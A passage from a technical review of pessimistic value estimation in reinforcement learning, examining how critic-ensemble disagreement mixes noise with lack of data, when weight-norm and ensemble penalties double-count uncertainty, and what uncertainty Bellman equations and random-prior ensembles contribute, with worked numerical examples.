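Taking the minimum of two critics is the same as subtracting one standard deviation from their mean. If they give 8 and 12, the mean is 10, σ is 2 and the minimum is 8. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use the minimum of N critics and approximate its expected value. If the critics' values come from a normal distribution, the expected minimum is below the mean by about 0.6 of that distribution's standard deviations with 2 critics, 1.6 with 10 and 3.0 with 500. Adding critics therefore makes the agent more pessimistic even if the underlying uncertainty is the same.

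*Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2023) uses the average absolute difference between pairs of critics, whose expected size doesn't depend on the number of critics. With two critics, subtracting 0.5 times this difference from their mean gives the lower of the two estimates. Cetin and Celiktutan also measured the error in value estimates over ten runs of two simple agents. The average error varied between tasks, between stages of training and between random seeds on the same task, so they argue that no fixed coefficient can cancel it.

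Some agents use both the minimum and the standard deviation of the critics' estimates. *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures* (Soffair and Katz, 2026) uses the target r + γ[min Qᵢ − ασ]. With two critics, min Qᵢ = Q̄ − σ, so the target equals r + γ[Q̄ − (1 + α)σ] and the extra term only increases the coefficient on σ. Soffair and Katz report average improvements of 18 to 19 per cent over two standard agents at α = 0.2. For a pair of critics, these improvements are evidence that more pessimism helped, since the extra term contains no new information.

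### Noise divided by samples

The variance of the average of n independent payouts is the noise variance divided by n. An ideal ensemble's epistemic variance would equal this number if the agent had no other information about the action.

| Noise variance | Payouts seen | Variance of the estimated mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

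An action with noise variance 100 and 100 payouts correctly gets the same entry as one with noise variance 1 and a single payout, because the agent is equally unsure of both means. A penalty meant to guard against errors in the estimated mean should therefore be the same for both actions. However, one more payout halves the variance of the estimated mean for the quieter action, but only lowers it from 1 to 0.99 for the noisier one.

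So wider disagreement about noisy actions is partly correct. But if the spread stayed large once there were enough payouts to estimate the mean accurately, noise would be contaminating the measure of epistemic uncertainty. An experiment that only compares noisy states with quiet ones can't distinguish this contamination from the legitimate dependence on noise.

The variance between critics in an actual ensemble doesn't automatically match the formula. After 100 payouts from the coin action, half of them 0 and half 20, the variance of the estimated mean is 1. If each critic averages its own resample of 100 payouts, drawn with replacement, the variance between critics is also about 1. If they all average the original 100 payouts, they all output 10 and the variance between them is zero.

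Resampling also fails when there is very little data. With only one payout, every resample is identical, so the spread is again zero. On average, resampling n payouts gives (n − 1)/n of the correct variance, which is half with two payouts and 99% with 100. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds a fixed random function to each critic to keep some disagreement where data are scarce.

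*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) derives the spread of an ensemble of neural critics that differ only in their initial weights, in the limit of infinitely wide networks. The rewards appear in the formula for the mean but not in the one for the spread, which depends on which states and actions are in the data and on how the network generalises between them. Adding noise to the recorded rewards would therefore leave the spread unchanged, even though the noise makes the true values harder to estimate. At least in this limit, the spread of such an ensemble responds too little to reward noise, whereas ensembles are usually criticised for responding too much.

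### Disagreement that more data does not remove

Lack of data still causes much of the disagreement in practice. Training pulls the critics towards the same targets for actions in the dataset, but they can differ on other actions. An and colleagues checked this with ten critics on a simulated running robot. Throughout training, the critics disagreed more about random actions than about actions from the policy that had collected the data. Soffair and Katz found that critics disagreed most when the data came from untrained agents and less when it came from partly or fully trained ones, although for one robot they disagreed little whichever dataset was used.

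Other causes can keep the spread high when data are plentiful. One is a learning rate that never falls. Suppose each critic moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards every new payout of the coin action. The variance of its estimate then settles at

0.1 × 100 / (2 − 0.1) ≈ 5.3.

If the critics process the payouts in separate random orders, the variance between them is roughly the variance of each critic's own estimate, about 5. A plain average of 10,000 payouts would have a variance of 0.01, about 500 times smaller. The critics' disagreement is therefore contaminated by aleatoric noise, in proportion to that noise. If all the critics process the payouts in the same order, any difference between them shrinks by a tenth at each step and approaches zero.

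Overfitting can have a similar effect. In the earlier example, the states lie on a line, the true value is always 10, and each return is 0 or 20. Suppose each critic is trained on a random half of the data and outputs the return of the nearest state in its half. At any state in the data, about half the critics output that state's own return, and the others output a neighbour's. The variance between critics averages about 67, whether there are 100 returns or 10,000. If the critics smoothed over neighbouring states, the variance would shrink as data accumulated.

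Some disagreement also comes from unfinished or unstable training. A critic estimates the value of the current policy, so its targets move whenever the actor changes, and some critics may catch up sooner than others. More training with the policy held fixed could remove this disagreement without any new data. *BCPPO* describes critic disagreement as sensitivity to training data and optimisation, and uses it only to make the actor more cautious. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) attributes high disagreement to sparse data or conflicting learning signals but calls all of it epistemic. Conflicting signals may come from noise, in which case only the part of the disagreement that shrinks with more data is epistemic.

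Disagreement also depends on the network's width and how its weights are scaled. Ghasemipour and colleagues varied the width of their critics from 32 to 32,768 units, using the same small problem and data throughout. With the weight scaling that their theory assumes, disagreement became very small as the networks grew wider. With a different scaling, which lets wide networks keep learning new features, even the widest critics kept a sensible pattern of disagreement.

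### Agreement on a wrong value

Critics can also agree when they are all wrong. Suppose three positions in a corridor have values of 10, 0 and 10, and each critic can only fit a straight line. With plenty of data from all three positions, every critic converges to the same flat line at 6.7. Their spread is zero however many critics there are, but their estimate for the middle position is too high by 6.7.

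The same is true of any error that all members share, such as the one caused by the hidden lamp. If one actor chooses the next action for every critic's target, it can favor actions whose values are overestimated, which raises all the critics' estimates together.

Small ensembles can also agree by chance. Two values drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 are within 0.2 of each other about 11 per cent of the time. Heavy-tailed errors make variance estimates from small samples less reliable, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Gaussian Temporal Difference Error for Uncertainty-aware Reinforcement Learning*. They found such tails in the gaps between critics' outputs and their Bellman targets.

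### Shared and independent targets

Whether disagreement passes from one state to another depends on how the agent computes its targets. With independent targets, each critic learns from its own estimate of the next state, so

yᵢ = r + γQᵢ(s′, a′).

With shared targets, the agent combines the critics' estimates, usually by taking the minimum or subtracting a standard deviation, and then trains every critic towards the result.

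In an example chain, state A leads to B and B leads to C, with no rewards along the way and γ = 0.9. There are plenty of data on A and B but none on C, where two critics estimate values of 5 and 15. The critics' shared target is the mean minus one standard deviation.

| State | Critics, independent targets | Mean minus σ | Critics, shared targets | Mean minus σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 5 and 15 | 5 | 5 and 15 | 5 |
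| B | 4.5 and 13.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 4.5 |
| A | 4.05 and 12.15 | 4.05 | 4.05 and 4.05 | 4.05 |

Independent and shared targets give the same penalised value at every state, but not always the same spread. With independent targets, the spread at A is 4.05, which reflects the uncertainty about where A leads. With shared targets, it is zero because the uncertainty about C has already lowered the mean. This lack of disagreement would make A's value look well known.

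The penalised values can differ too. Suppose B leads to C or D with equal probability, and the critics' errors at the two states are independent, each with a standard deviation of 5. With independent targets, some of the errors cancel and the standard deviation of the average is about 3.5. Shared targets subtract 5 at each state, and so 5 from the average. This penalises the worst case at each state separately, even when both are unlikely to happen together.

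Ghasemipour and colleagues show that shared targets can even make the agent optimistic, because lowering a neural network's target at one point can raise its output at another. Suppose two next-state actions, X and Y, have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and γ is 0.5. The penalty at Y lowers one training target by 5. If this raises the network's estimate at X by 2.5, then X ends up 1.5 higher than it would have been without pessimism, even after the agent subtracts X's own standard deviation. Independent targets avoid this because the agent subtracts the standard deviation only once, from an unpenalised mean, and a standard deviation cannot be negative.

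Their theorem makes this precise for infinitely wide networks. Let C be a matrix that describes how the network generalises from the recorded actions to the next actions that the policy would take. Let eᵢ be the part of critic i's estimates that comes from its random initial weights after one round of training. After many rounds, the penalties approach

independent: √E[((1 + γC + γ²C² + …)eᵢ)²]

shared: (1 + γC + γ²C² + …)√E[eᵢ²],

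where the squares and roots apply to each entry separately. The independent version carries each critic's error along the chain of states before measuring the spread. The shared version measures the spread first and then carries it along the chain, and if C has negative entries the result can be negative. Under shared targets, the spread itself is the same after every round of training, so it never comes to include uncertainty about later states.

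Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated linear critics on random data to see whether negative penalties were easy to find. They used 30-dimensional states and actions, with five episodes of five steps each. They ran the simulation 1,000 times and discarded runs in which training might diverge. In 221 of the remaining runs, the shared penalty raised at least one value instead of lowering it.

They also trained 64 small critics on a line from −1 to 1, with rewards near the right-hand end and all data removed from the middle third. The policy they evaluated always moved right, so it had to cross the gap from any state to its left. The values of those states should therefore be uncertain, even where there are plenty of data. Independent targets produced this pattern. Shared targets also gave a reasonable lower bound in this case, much as in the A–B–C chain.

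The difference mattered more on D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. On simulated robots that run or hop, four critics with a shared mean-minus-deviation target did worse than a single critic. Four critics with a shared minimum did about as well as four with independent targets, but going to 64 critics markedly hurt the shared minimum on 7 of 12 datasets. Both shared versions failed completely in mazes where a four-legged robot has to combine pieces of different recorded routes. The scores with independent targets, compared with those of a strong earlier method called IQL, were:

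| Maze dataset | IQL | 4 critics | 64 critics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium, play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

The code for shared and independent targets differed by only two lines. The comparison with IQL is less controlled, because most of the best settings also included a separate penalty on actions outside the dataset. Ensembles that shared most of their weights did well on the simpler robots, but most of their settings failed in the mazes.

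### Making critics disagree

An and colleagues nevertheless got strong results from a shared minimum. Their agent, SAC-N, is the widely used soft actor-critic algorithm (SAC) with N critics instead of two. On 18 D4RL datasets, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, SAC-N averaged 84.5. Ordinary SAC averaged 16.2, and a leading method that penalises unfamiliar actions without an ensemble averaged 73.7. But SAC-N sometimes needed up to 500 critics.

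The reason, they found, was that the critics were too similar just outside the data. If all the critics agree at a recorded action a, then at a small distance k in direction w their variance is approximately

k² wᵀ Var(∇ₐQᵢ) w,

where ∇ₐQᵢ is the slope of critic i with respect to the action. Suppose two critics both give 10 at a recorded action. If their slopes are 2.0 and 2.2, they give 12 and 12.2 one unit away, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the slopes are 2 and −2, they give 12 and 8, with a standard deviation of 2. The data are equally silent about the new action in both cases.

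The paper's second agent, EDAC (Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic), adds a term to the training loss that penalises critics whose slopes point in the same direction. It averaged 85.2 on the same datasets. On the hopping robot, it needed fewer than 50 critics, while SAC-N needed 200 to 500. The benefit was largest on a robotic hand task with only 5,000 recorded steps, where EDAC scored 52.1 and SAC-N scored 9.5.

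Diversification makes the penalty more useful but the size of the spread harder to interpret. The coefficient on the diversity term partly determines how fast disagreement grows away from the data, so a spread of 2 doesn't mean that the value is uncertain by 2. Ranking actions by their spread may still be informative, because the ordinary training loss still pulls the critics together on recorded actions.

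The experiments show that disagreement can identify unfamiliar actions, but they do not show how it responds to randomness in the environment, because the simulated robots in these benchmarks have deterministic physics.

### Have researchers tested whether ensembles confuse noise with ignorance?

A direct test would vary the noise and the number of samples separately. Disagreement among the critics should rise with noise when there are few samples, and fall towards zero at every noise level as the number of samples grows. Recent papers often state that ensemble disagreement mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but most don't run such a test.

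Citing earlier work, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) write in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that ensembles often conflate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Their agent considers a set of plausible values for all the actions together and plans for the worst member of the set, instead of taking the critics' minimum for each action. In their best ensemble version, the set is an ellipsoid that covers 90 per cent of the critics' estimates. In a simulated moon-landing task with 1,000 recorded steps, this version scored 97, compared with 69 for SAC-N. With 100,000 steps, the scores were 104 and 98.

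Those results support their method when data are scarce, but they don't test the claim about conflation, because the main experiments varied the size of the dataset and how cautious the data-collecting policy was but kept the noise in each environment the same. The ellipsoid comes from the mean and covariance of the critics' estimates, so any noise that contaminates the critics' spread would also contaminate the ellipsoid. A version with a single network in place of the ensemble gets its spread from a different source, but the experiments didn't vary the noise for that version either. Chenreddy and Delage do identify the opposite problem. With a shared target and no regularisation, their training loss has a solution with no spread, however little data there is.

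According to *Ensemble-MIX* (2025), which trains several agents together, disagreement between its critics mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because the agents act partly at random and don't know one another's policies. The paper cites an earlier study that injected noise into an environment and used the variability of an ensemble to find the noisy states. That result shows that ensembles respond to noise, but with limited data even an ideal measure of epistemic uncertainty would do so. The study would show that disagreement includes aleatoric uncertainty only if the noisy states still stood out after the agent had enough samples to know their values.

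*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares measures of uncertainty where the amount of noise varies between states. It finds that when models predict both outcomes and the noise in them, their total predictive variance combines noise with the models' ignorance. This would be true even of perfect models, because the total includes the predicted noise by definition. The spread of ordinary critics doesn't include predicted noise, because each critic outputs only a mean, so the finding doesn't transfer directly to them.

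Some agents estimate noise separately instead of inferring it from the spread of the critics' predictions. Kim and colleagues give each critic an extra output for the noise in its errors and treat the variance between critics only as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses an ensemble whose members each predict a distribution of returns.

In Zhang and Zheng's highly random bus simulation, the version of their agent with only the ensemble penalty was the least stable of those they compared. They describe this as a failure they observed, not as proof that variance between critics identifies noise in the environment.

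## Double-counting defined and worked through in small models

Scarce data can increase both the norm of a critic's weights and the disagreement among several critics. An agent that subtracts a penalty for each may therefore count the same epistemic uncertainty twice. Zhang and Zheng deny that their two penalties do this. Small worked models can show when two such penalties overlap, once double-counting has an exact definition.

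### What counts as charging twice

Suppose a designer wants to lower each value estimate by one standard deviation of the agent's uncertainty about that value. Double-counting means that the agent subtracts more than this because the penalty includes one source of uncertainty more than once. We can test for it by removing one source, keeping everything else the same, and measuring the drop in the total penalty. If the standard deviation falls by 1 and the penalty falls by 2, the agent was double-counting that source.

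Double-counting can happen in three ways. Two estimators can respond to the same source of uncertainty, the agent can add standard deviations where it should add variances, or it can repeat a penalty at every step even though the uncertainty grows more slowly than the number of steps.

Some double-counting is harmless. With two critics, for example, Soffair and Katz's extra term only raises the coefficient on the standard deviation. If an agent subtracted the same penalty exactly twice from every value, halving the coefficient would fix it. But no single coefficient is right if the factor by which the penalty is overcounted differs between actions or changes during training.

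### Weight norms that contain the ensemble's spread

Take N linear critics with weight vectors w₁ to w_N and average weights w̄. Then

(1/N) Σ‖wᵢ‖² = ‖w̄‖² + (1/N) Σ‖wᵢ − w̄‖².

The mean squared norm of the ensemble members' weights equals the squared norm of their mean plus their mean squared distance from that mean. For example, critics with weights (4, 3) and (2, 5) have squared norms of 25 and 29, which average 27. Their mean is (3, 4), with a squared norm of 25, and each critic is at a squared distance of 2 from it.

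The distance term is also the ensemble's variance. At a state with features ψ, critic i differs from the mean by (wᵢ − w̄)·ψ. If the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1, then averaging the square of this difference over states and critics gives the mean squared distance between the weights. So the ensemble variance, averaged over states, is one of the two terms that make up the squared norm. (This leaves out the bias weight, as before.)

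How much of the norm it makes up depends on the amount of data. Consider again the linear critic with 50 features, a true weight vector of length 3 and returns whose noise has a standard deviation of 10. Suppose there are many such critics, each with its own independent dataset:

| Returns per critic | Squared norm of the true weights | Ensemble variance | Mean squared norm | Ensemble's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
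| 100 | 9 | 50 | 59 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 5 | 14 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5% |

If the true weights were zero, the ensemble variance would make up 100 per cent of the expected squared norm at every sample size, and the agent would penalise the same quantity twice. With only a few critics, their mean w̄ also contains some of the error. With two critics it contains half, so the measured spread is only half of the squared norm, although the whole norm still comes from lack of data.

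Agents usually subtract a norm and a standard deviation, not their squares, but the two penalties still overlap. With 100 returns, the norm is about 7.7 and the ensemble's standard deviation is about 7.1. With unlimited data, the norm would fall to 3 and the standard deviation to zero. If each has a coefficient of 1, the total penalty would fall by about 11.8, but the designer intended a penalty of only 7.1 for lack of data.

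Sums of absolute weights, which Zhang and Zheng use, behave a little differently. If a weight's true value is zero and its error is normally distributed, the estimated weight's average absolute value is about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the error, so the overlap is again complete. If the true value is 3 and the error has a standard deviation of 1, positive and negative errors almost cancel and the average stays close to 3. The overlap therefore comes mainly from weights that are small compared with their errors.

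This argument has two limits. First, the weight-norm penalty is the same for every action, so it doubles the average penalty for epistemic uncertainty without doubling it at each action. Second, the link between distance in weights and disagreement in values does not carry over to deep critics. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the weight vector but leaves every output the same, so two critics can be far apart in weights and agree perfectly. The identity still holds for their weights, but the distance term measures disagreement only for the final layer, and only if the critics share the features below it.

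### Adding standard deviations

Suppose the error in an agent's estimate of an action's mean reward has a standard deviation of 3, and the error in its estimate of the next state's value has a standard deviation of 4. If the errors are independent, their variances add to 9 + 16 = 25, so the total error has a standard deviation of 5. An agent that penalizes each error separately by its standard deviation subtracts 7 instead of 5. Subtracting 7 would be correct only if the two errors were perfectly positively correlated.

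*The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2017) uses a choice between two actions to show that the overcount grows with the number of parts. One action gives a single reward with variance σ² and ends the episode. The other leads through a chain of H states, each with an independent reward of variance σ²/H. After n tries of each, the agent is equally unsure of both totals, with a variance of σ²/n. But if it adds the standard deviations along the chain, it gets σ√(H/n), which is √H times too large.

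They were concerned with exploration, where the sum is a bonus that makes the agent try the chain too often. In a simulation with ten-step chains, the agent with the inflated bonus took much longer to discover that the single reward was better. The same mistake makes a pessimistic agent undervalue long routes. Let σ = 10, n = 100 and H = 10, and let the single reward be worth 10 and the chain 12. Subtracting the correct standard deviation of 1 from each leaves 9 for the single reward and 11 for the chain, so the agent picks the chain. Adding the chain's ten standard deviations instead gives a penalty of about 3.2, which lowers the chain to 8.8, so the agent wrongly picks the single reward. It would need 1,000 tries of the chain to bring that penalty down to 1.

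### Charges that repeat at every step

In the earlier endless task with γ = 0.99, charging 1 in every Bellman target lowered the values by 100. Suppose that the charge is there because the agent's estimate of each step's mean reward has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the discounted total is then

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50.3,

so the standard deviation is about 7.1. The repeated charge is 14 times too large.

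Dividing the coefficient by 14 would correct this for endless tasks, but an action that ends the task at once is penalized for only one step, so its penalty would then be 14 times too small. With γ = 0.9, the penalty in an endless task is too large by a factor of about 4.4, so a coefficient tuned for one discount factor would be wrong for another.

The total of 100 is correct if the agent plays the same machine at every step and its estimate of the machine's mean payout has a standard deviation of 1. If that estimate is 1 too high, the same error repeats at every step without cancelling, and the estimated value is 100 too high. Whether a repeated penalty is double-counting therefore depends on whether the agent faces new unknowns at each step or the same one every time.

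An ensemble with independent targets can handle both situations because each critic carries its own errors from state to state. A critic that overrates the machine by 1 eventually overrates the value by 100, while unrelated errors partly cancel. A shared target with a penalty inside it subtracts that penalty at every step in both situations.

### The uncertainty Bellman equation

O'Donoghue and colleagues propose a way to carry variances from state to state without an ensemble. Their uncertainty Bellman equation has the same form as the ordinary one, with variances in place of rewards and values:

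u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² E[u(s′, a′)].

Here ν is the local uncertainty, which depends only on the agent's information about this state and action, and the expectation uses the agent's average model of the transitions. The discount is squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². In the ten-step chain, which has no discounting, each local term is σ²/(Hn), and the terms add up to σ²/n, the correct answer. To get a penalty or a bonus, the agent takes the square root at the end.

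The local term has one part for the reward and one for the transitions:

ν(s, a) = Var(r̂) + Q²_max Σ Var(p̂) / E[p̂],

where r̂ is the unknown mean reward, p̂ is the unknown probability of each next state, the sum is over next states, and Q_max is a bound on the size of any value. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that u is never smaller than the true variance of the value, provided that the agent cannot visit the same state twice in an episode. It can be a good deal larger. Suppose the agent knows that two next states are worth 0 and 20, and has reached each of them 50 times. The variance of its estimate is about 1, while the formula with Q_max = 20 gives about 4.

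The equation did well in 57 Atari games. O'Donoghue and colleagues gave DQN the same local estimate of uncertainty in two ways. One agent added its square root to every reward as an exploration bonus. The others passed the variance through the equation, either one step at a time or over up to 150 steps. The median scores, as a percentage of an expert human's, were:

| Agent | Median score |
| --- | --- |
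| DQN | 79 |
| DQN with a bonus at each step | 77 |
| DQN with the equation, one step | 95 |
| DQN with the equation, many steps | 126 |

This fits the argument that standard deviations should not accumulate over time, but the comparison is confounded because the agents also chose actions differently. The agents with the equation used Thompson sampling, while the agent with the bonus sometimes acted at random. The paper also acknowledges that Atari games break the assumptions behind the proof.

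The most important assumption fails when the agent revisits states. If the agent plays the single machine forever, the equation gives a variance of about 50, and so a standard deviation of 7.1, but the correct standard deviation is 100. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that loops can be removed from a task by making a separate copy of each state for each time step. But all the copies of the machine have the same unknown payout, so their errors are still not independent. Using the equation here would make a correct penalty 14 times too small.

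A milder problem remains even without loops. In the earlier case, B leads to C or D with equal probability, and the errors at C and D are independent, each with a variance of 25. Suppose C and D both have a mean value of 10 and the agent knows the odds. The errors partly cancel, so B's value has a variance of 12.5 (without discounting). The uncertainty Bellman equation instead averages the two variances and gives at least 25, as if B's value depended on only one of the two states.

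Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, correct this with a different local term. For a state s, their equation is

U(s) = γ²u(s) + γ² E[U(s′)],

u(s) = Var[V̄(s′)] − E[Var(V_m(s′) | m)].

V̄ is the average value across plausible models and V_m is the value under model m. The first variance is the total spread of the average next value under the average model. The second part is the aleatoric spread of the next value within a model, averaged over models. (They assume that rewards are known, so all the uncertainty comes from the transitions.)

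At B, the first variance is zero because both next states have an average value of 10. Within each model, the next value is V_C or V_D with equal probability, so its variance is (V_C − V_D)²/4, which averages 12.5 across models. The local term is therefore −12.5, and U(B) = 25 − 12.5 = 12.5. In their own example, Luis and colleagues get the true variance of 15.7, while a tighter version of the earlier bound gives 21.3.

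Randomness in the environment can reduce uncertainty about a state's value, because the value averages over several independent errors. If B always led to C, the variance would be 25. An estimate that ignores this averaging overestimates epistemic uncertainty where transitions are noisy. The result is correct only under assumptions similar to O'Donoghue's, that no state is revisited and that errors in the transitions from different states are independent. When these assumptions fail, the equation can produce negative variances, so Luis and colleagues set a lower limit on the local term, usually zero. With that limit, the variance at B would go back to 25.

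### An overcharge that works

*Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) reports that, with large neural networks, estimates of the local term were often only about 0.001, even where critics disagreed widely. It was hard to train a network to predict such small numbers. The term depends on how the average value varies between nearby next states, and this average can be nearly flat while the individual critics are far apart.

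Their replacement uses the whole variance between critics as the local term. Each critic's value already covers all future steps, so adding this term at every step counts future uncertainty repeatedly. If the critics had the same variance everywhere and γ were 0.99, the equation would multiply that variance by about 49 and the standard deviation by about 7. They acknowledge this and call the result an upper bound.

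The agent with the inflated estimate nevertheless performed best overall on six simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, and it beat the alternatives on four of them. One likely reason is that the standard deviation is multiplied by a coefficient before the agent uses it, so tuning the coefficient can absorb a constant inflation. The result is evidence that carrying disagreement from state to state gives a useful signal, but only weak evidence about how large the uncertainty term should be.

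The same paper tested an additional penalty for disagreement. In offline tasks, its agent subtracted the estimated uncertainty, and in some runs it also took each critic's value as the minimum of a pair. Across 12 datasets, the average score was 70.4 without the minimum and 70.2 with it. On the simulated hopping robot, the minimum made training steadier but did not raise scores by much. Most of the other methods improved substantially with the minimum, which suggests that their own penalties did not fully cover what the minimum penalizes.

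### When both penalties miss the agent's ignorance

Besides overlapping, two penalties can fail by both being zero where the agent has no data. Penalizing the weights during training can cause this.

Take a critic with a single weight w, which is the value of one action. The agent has n returns from that action, each equal to w plus noise with a variance of 4. Ridge regression adds λw² to the squared error, and the fitted weight is the sum of the returns divided by n + λ. With λ = 4 and an independent dataset for each critic, the variance between critics is

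4n/(n + 4)².

We can compare this with the correct answer for an agent that starts with a prior, its belief about w before it sees any data. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior, its belief after n returns, has variance 4/(n + 4).

| Returns | Variance between critics | Posterior variance | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
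| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 96 | 0.038 | 0.04 | 0.0016 |

With 96 returns the ensemble is almost exactly right. With none, its spread is zero, indicating complete certainty, because the ridge penalty has pulled every critic's weight to zero. The norm of the weights is zero too, so an agent that subtracts both the norm and the spread would apply no penalty to an action it has never tried. The spread rises with the first few returns and peaks at four, so in a check that began at four returns, it would fall with more data, as an epistemic measure should.

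Critics can also agree for reasons other than regularisation. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with eleven data points spaced evenly from −1 to 1, where the target is 5 at the last point and 0 at all the others. Ordinary networks with different starting weights fitted the points, and their predictions had almost no spread anywhere, even outside the data. An ensemble trained on resampled data had a wide spread to the right of the data, because some resamples leave out the last point. It had almost no spread to the left, because the nearby targets are zero in every resample. Luis and colleagues suspect a similar effect in a pendulum task with rare rewards, where most critics may settle on values near zero before the agent has found any reward.

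*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows that the ridge coefficient matching a Bayesian prior is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Here that ratio is 4/1, which is why the example uses λ = 4. If the returns had a noise variance of 100, with the same prior variance, λ should be 100. The right size for a weight penalty in the training loss therefore depends on aleatoric uncertainty.

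This connection between weights and noise is real, but it gives little support to subtracting a weight norm from values. The ridge penalty moves an estimate towards the prior mean from above or below. With four returns and λ = 4, it halves the estimate, so an average return of 10 becomes 5 and an average of −10 rises to −5. One coefficient also can't suit actions with different amounts of noise. If λ = 4 but an action's returns have a noise variance of 100, then after four returns the variance between critics is 6.25, while the posterior variance is 0.96. The ensemble therefore overstates uncertainty about this action, although the same coefficient makes it understate uncertainty about an untried one.

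### Random priors and anchors

The missing part of the variance in the table is 16/(n + 4)². To put it back, each critic can shrink towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero. A critic with draw θ̃ then has a fitted weight of

(sum of returns + 4θ̃) / (n + 4).

The draws have a variance of 1, so they contribute 16/(n + 4)² to the variance between critics. With no data, each critic's weight is its own draw, so the variance between critics is 1, as it should be.

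The critics can also share the same returns if we add separate noise, with a variance of 4, to each critic's targets. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* proves that combining noisy targets with prior draws gives exact samples from the posterior for any linear critic with normally distributed noise of a known size. The proof applies whether we penalise the critic's distance from the random weights or add a fixed function with random weights to its output and train the rest of the network with that function in place.

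Penalising distance from the initial weights and adding random functions are equivalent for linear critics, but they behaved very differently for deep ones. The paper tested ensembles of 20 on a grid where the agent drops one row per step and gets a reward only if it moves right every time. Penalising distance from the initial weights had very little effect, and only the ensemble with added random functions could solve the large grids. That ensemble was also the only agent tested that obtained any positive reward on a task that requires swinging up and balancing a pole. The paper suggests that keeping many weights near their starting points may do little to constrain the network's output values.

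The data cannot determine the scale of the random functions for actions that the agent has never tried. In the pole task, small random functions let the agent settle early on doing nothing, while the effect of large ones took a long time to fade. For a pessimistic agent, the scale directly sets the penalty for an untried action, so raising the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 raises the penalty from 1 to 10.

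*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2018) develops the version that penalises distance, called anchored ensembling. Each network has an anchor, a random set of weights drawn from a chosen distribution. The method adds no noise to the targets, so the anchors have to produce all of the spread. In the one-weight example, the anchors would need a variance of 1 + n/4, which is 1 with no data and 25 with 96 returns. In general, the right distribution depends on how strongly the data constrain each combination of weights, which is usually impossible to work out in advance for a neural network.

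Pearce and colleagues therefore draw the anchors from the prior, whatever the amount of data. In the example, only the last column of the table then contributes to the ensemble's variance. This variance is correct with no returns, half the correct value with four, and too small by a factor of 25 with 96 (0.0016 instead of 0.04). They prove that the method usually underestimates variance, but is exact for weights that the data do not affect and in the limit where weights are perfectly correlated, so that a change in one can make up for a change in another. They argue that large networks partly meet these conditions, and on small problems their ensembles' predictions looked very similar to those of exact Bayesian methods.

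*RewardUQ* (2026) uses the same device in a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, which score a language model's answers for how much people would like them. One of its methods trains 20 small networks on top of a shared language model and keeps them diverse by penalising the distance of each network's weights from their random starting values. The experiments used no ordinary weight decay, which would pull the weights towards zero. *RewardUQ* tuned the strength of the anchoring separately for each of ten base models, and for two of them the best setting was no anchoring. Anchoring therefore didn't help every model, but this doesn't show that it failed to preserve disagreement between the networks, because the tuning selected for accurate and well-calibrated predictions about preferences.

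Anchors can also bring back the overlap that ridge regression hid. In the one-weight example, the anchored critics' weights at an untried action have a mean square of 1 and a variance of 1 across the ensemble. An agent that penalized both the squared norm and the ensemble variance would count the same missing data twice, whereas under plain ridge regression both penalties would be zero.

Adding a fixed random function avoids this at first, if the norm covers only the trainable weights. With no data, the trainable weight is zero and the spread between critics comes entirely from the random functions. But as data accumulate, each critic's trainable weight must cancel its random function. If the action's true value is zero, the mean square of the trainable weights approaches 1 while the variance between critics approaches zero. The norm penalty would then be largest when the critics' estimates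 were almost exact.

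## Evidence from agents that combine, replace or merge the penalties

If a weight penalty and an ensemble penalty account for the same thing, an agent that already has one should gain little from the other, and may do worse with both. Zhang and Zheng's comparison covers a single bus simulation, where the version with only the ensemble penalty was the least stable. Other researchers have tested related methods much more broadly, mostly on simulated robots. None of their methods described here subtracts a weight norm from the Bellman target, so these tests are only indirect evidence.

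### A test of 64 designs

The largest of these tests comes from Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*. They started from SAC and added at most one method from each of three families:

| Family | Methods | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critic | Minimum of two critics; a pessimism coefficient chosen to maximise returns (TOP); Cetin and Celiktutan's learned coefficient (GPL) | Less overestimation |
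| Network | Layer normalisation; spectral normalisation; weight decay | Less overfitting |
| Plasticity | Periodic resets of all weights; a different activation function; an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss | Keeping the ability to learn |

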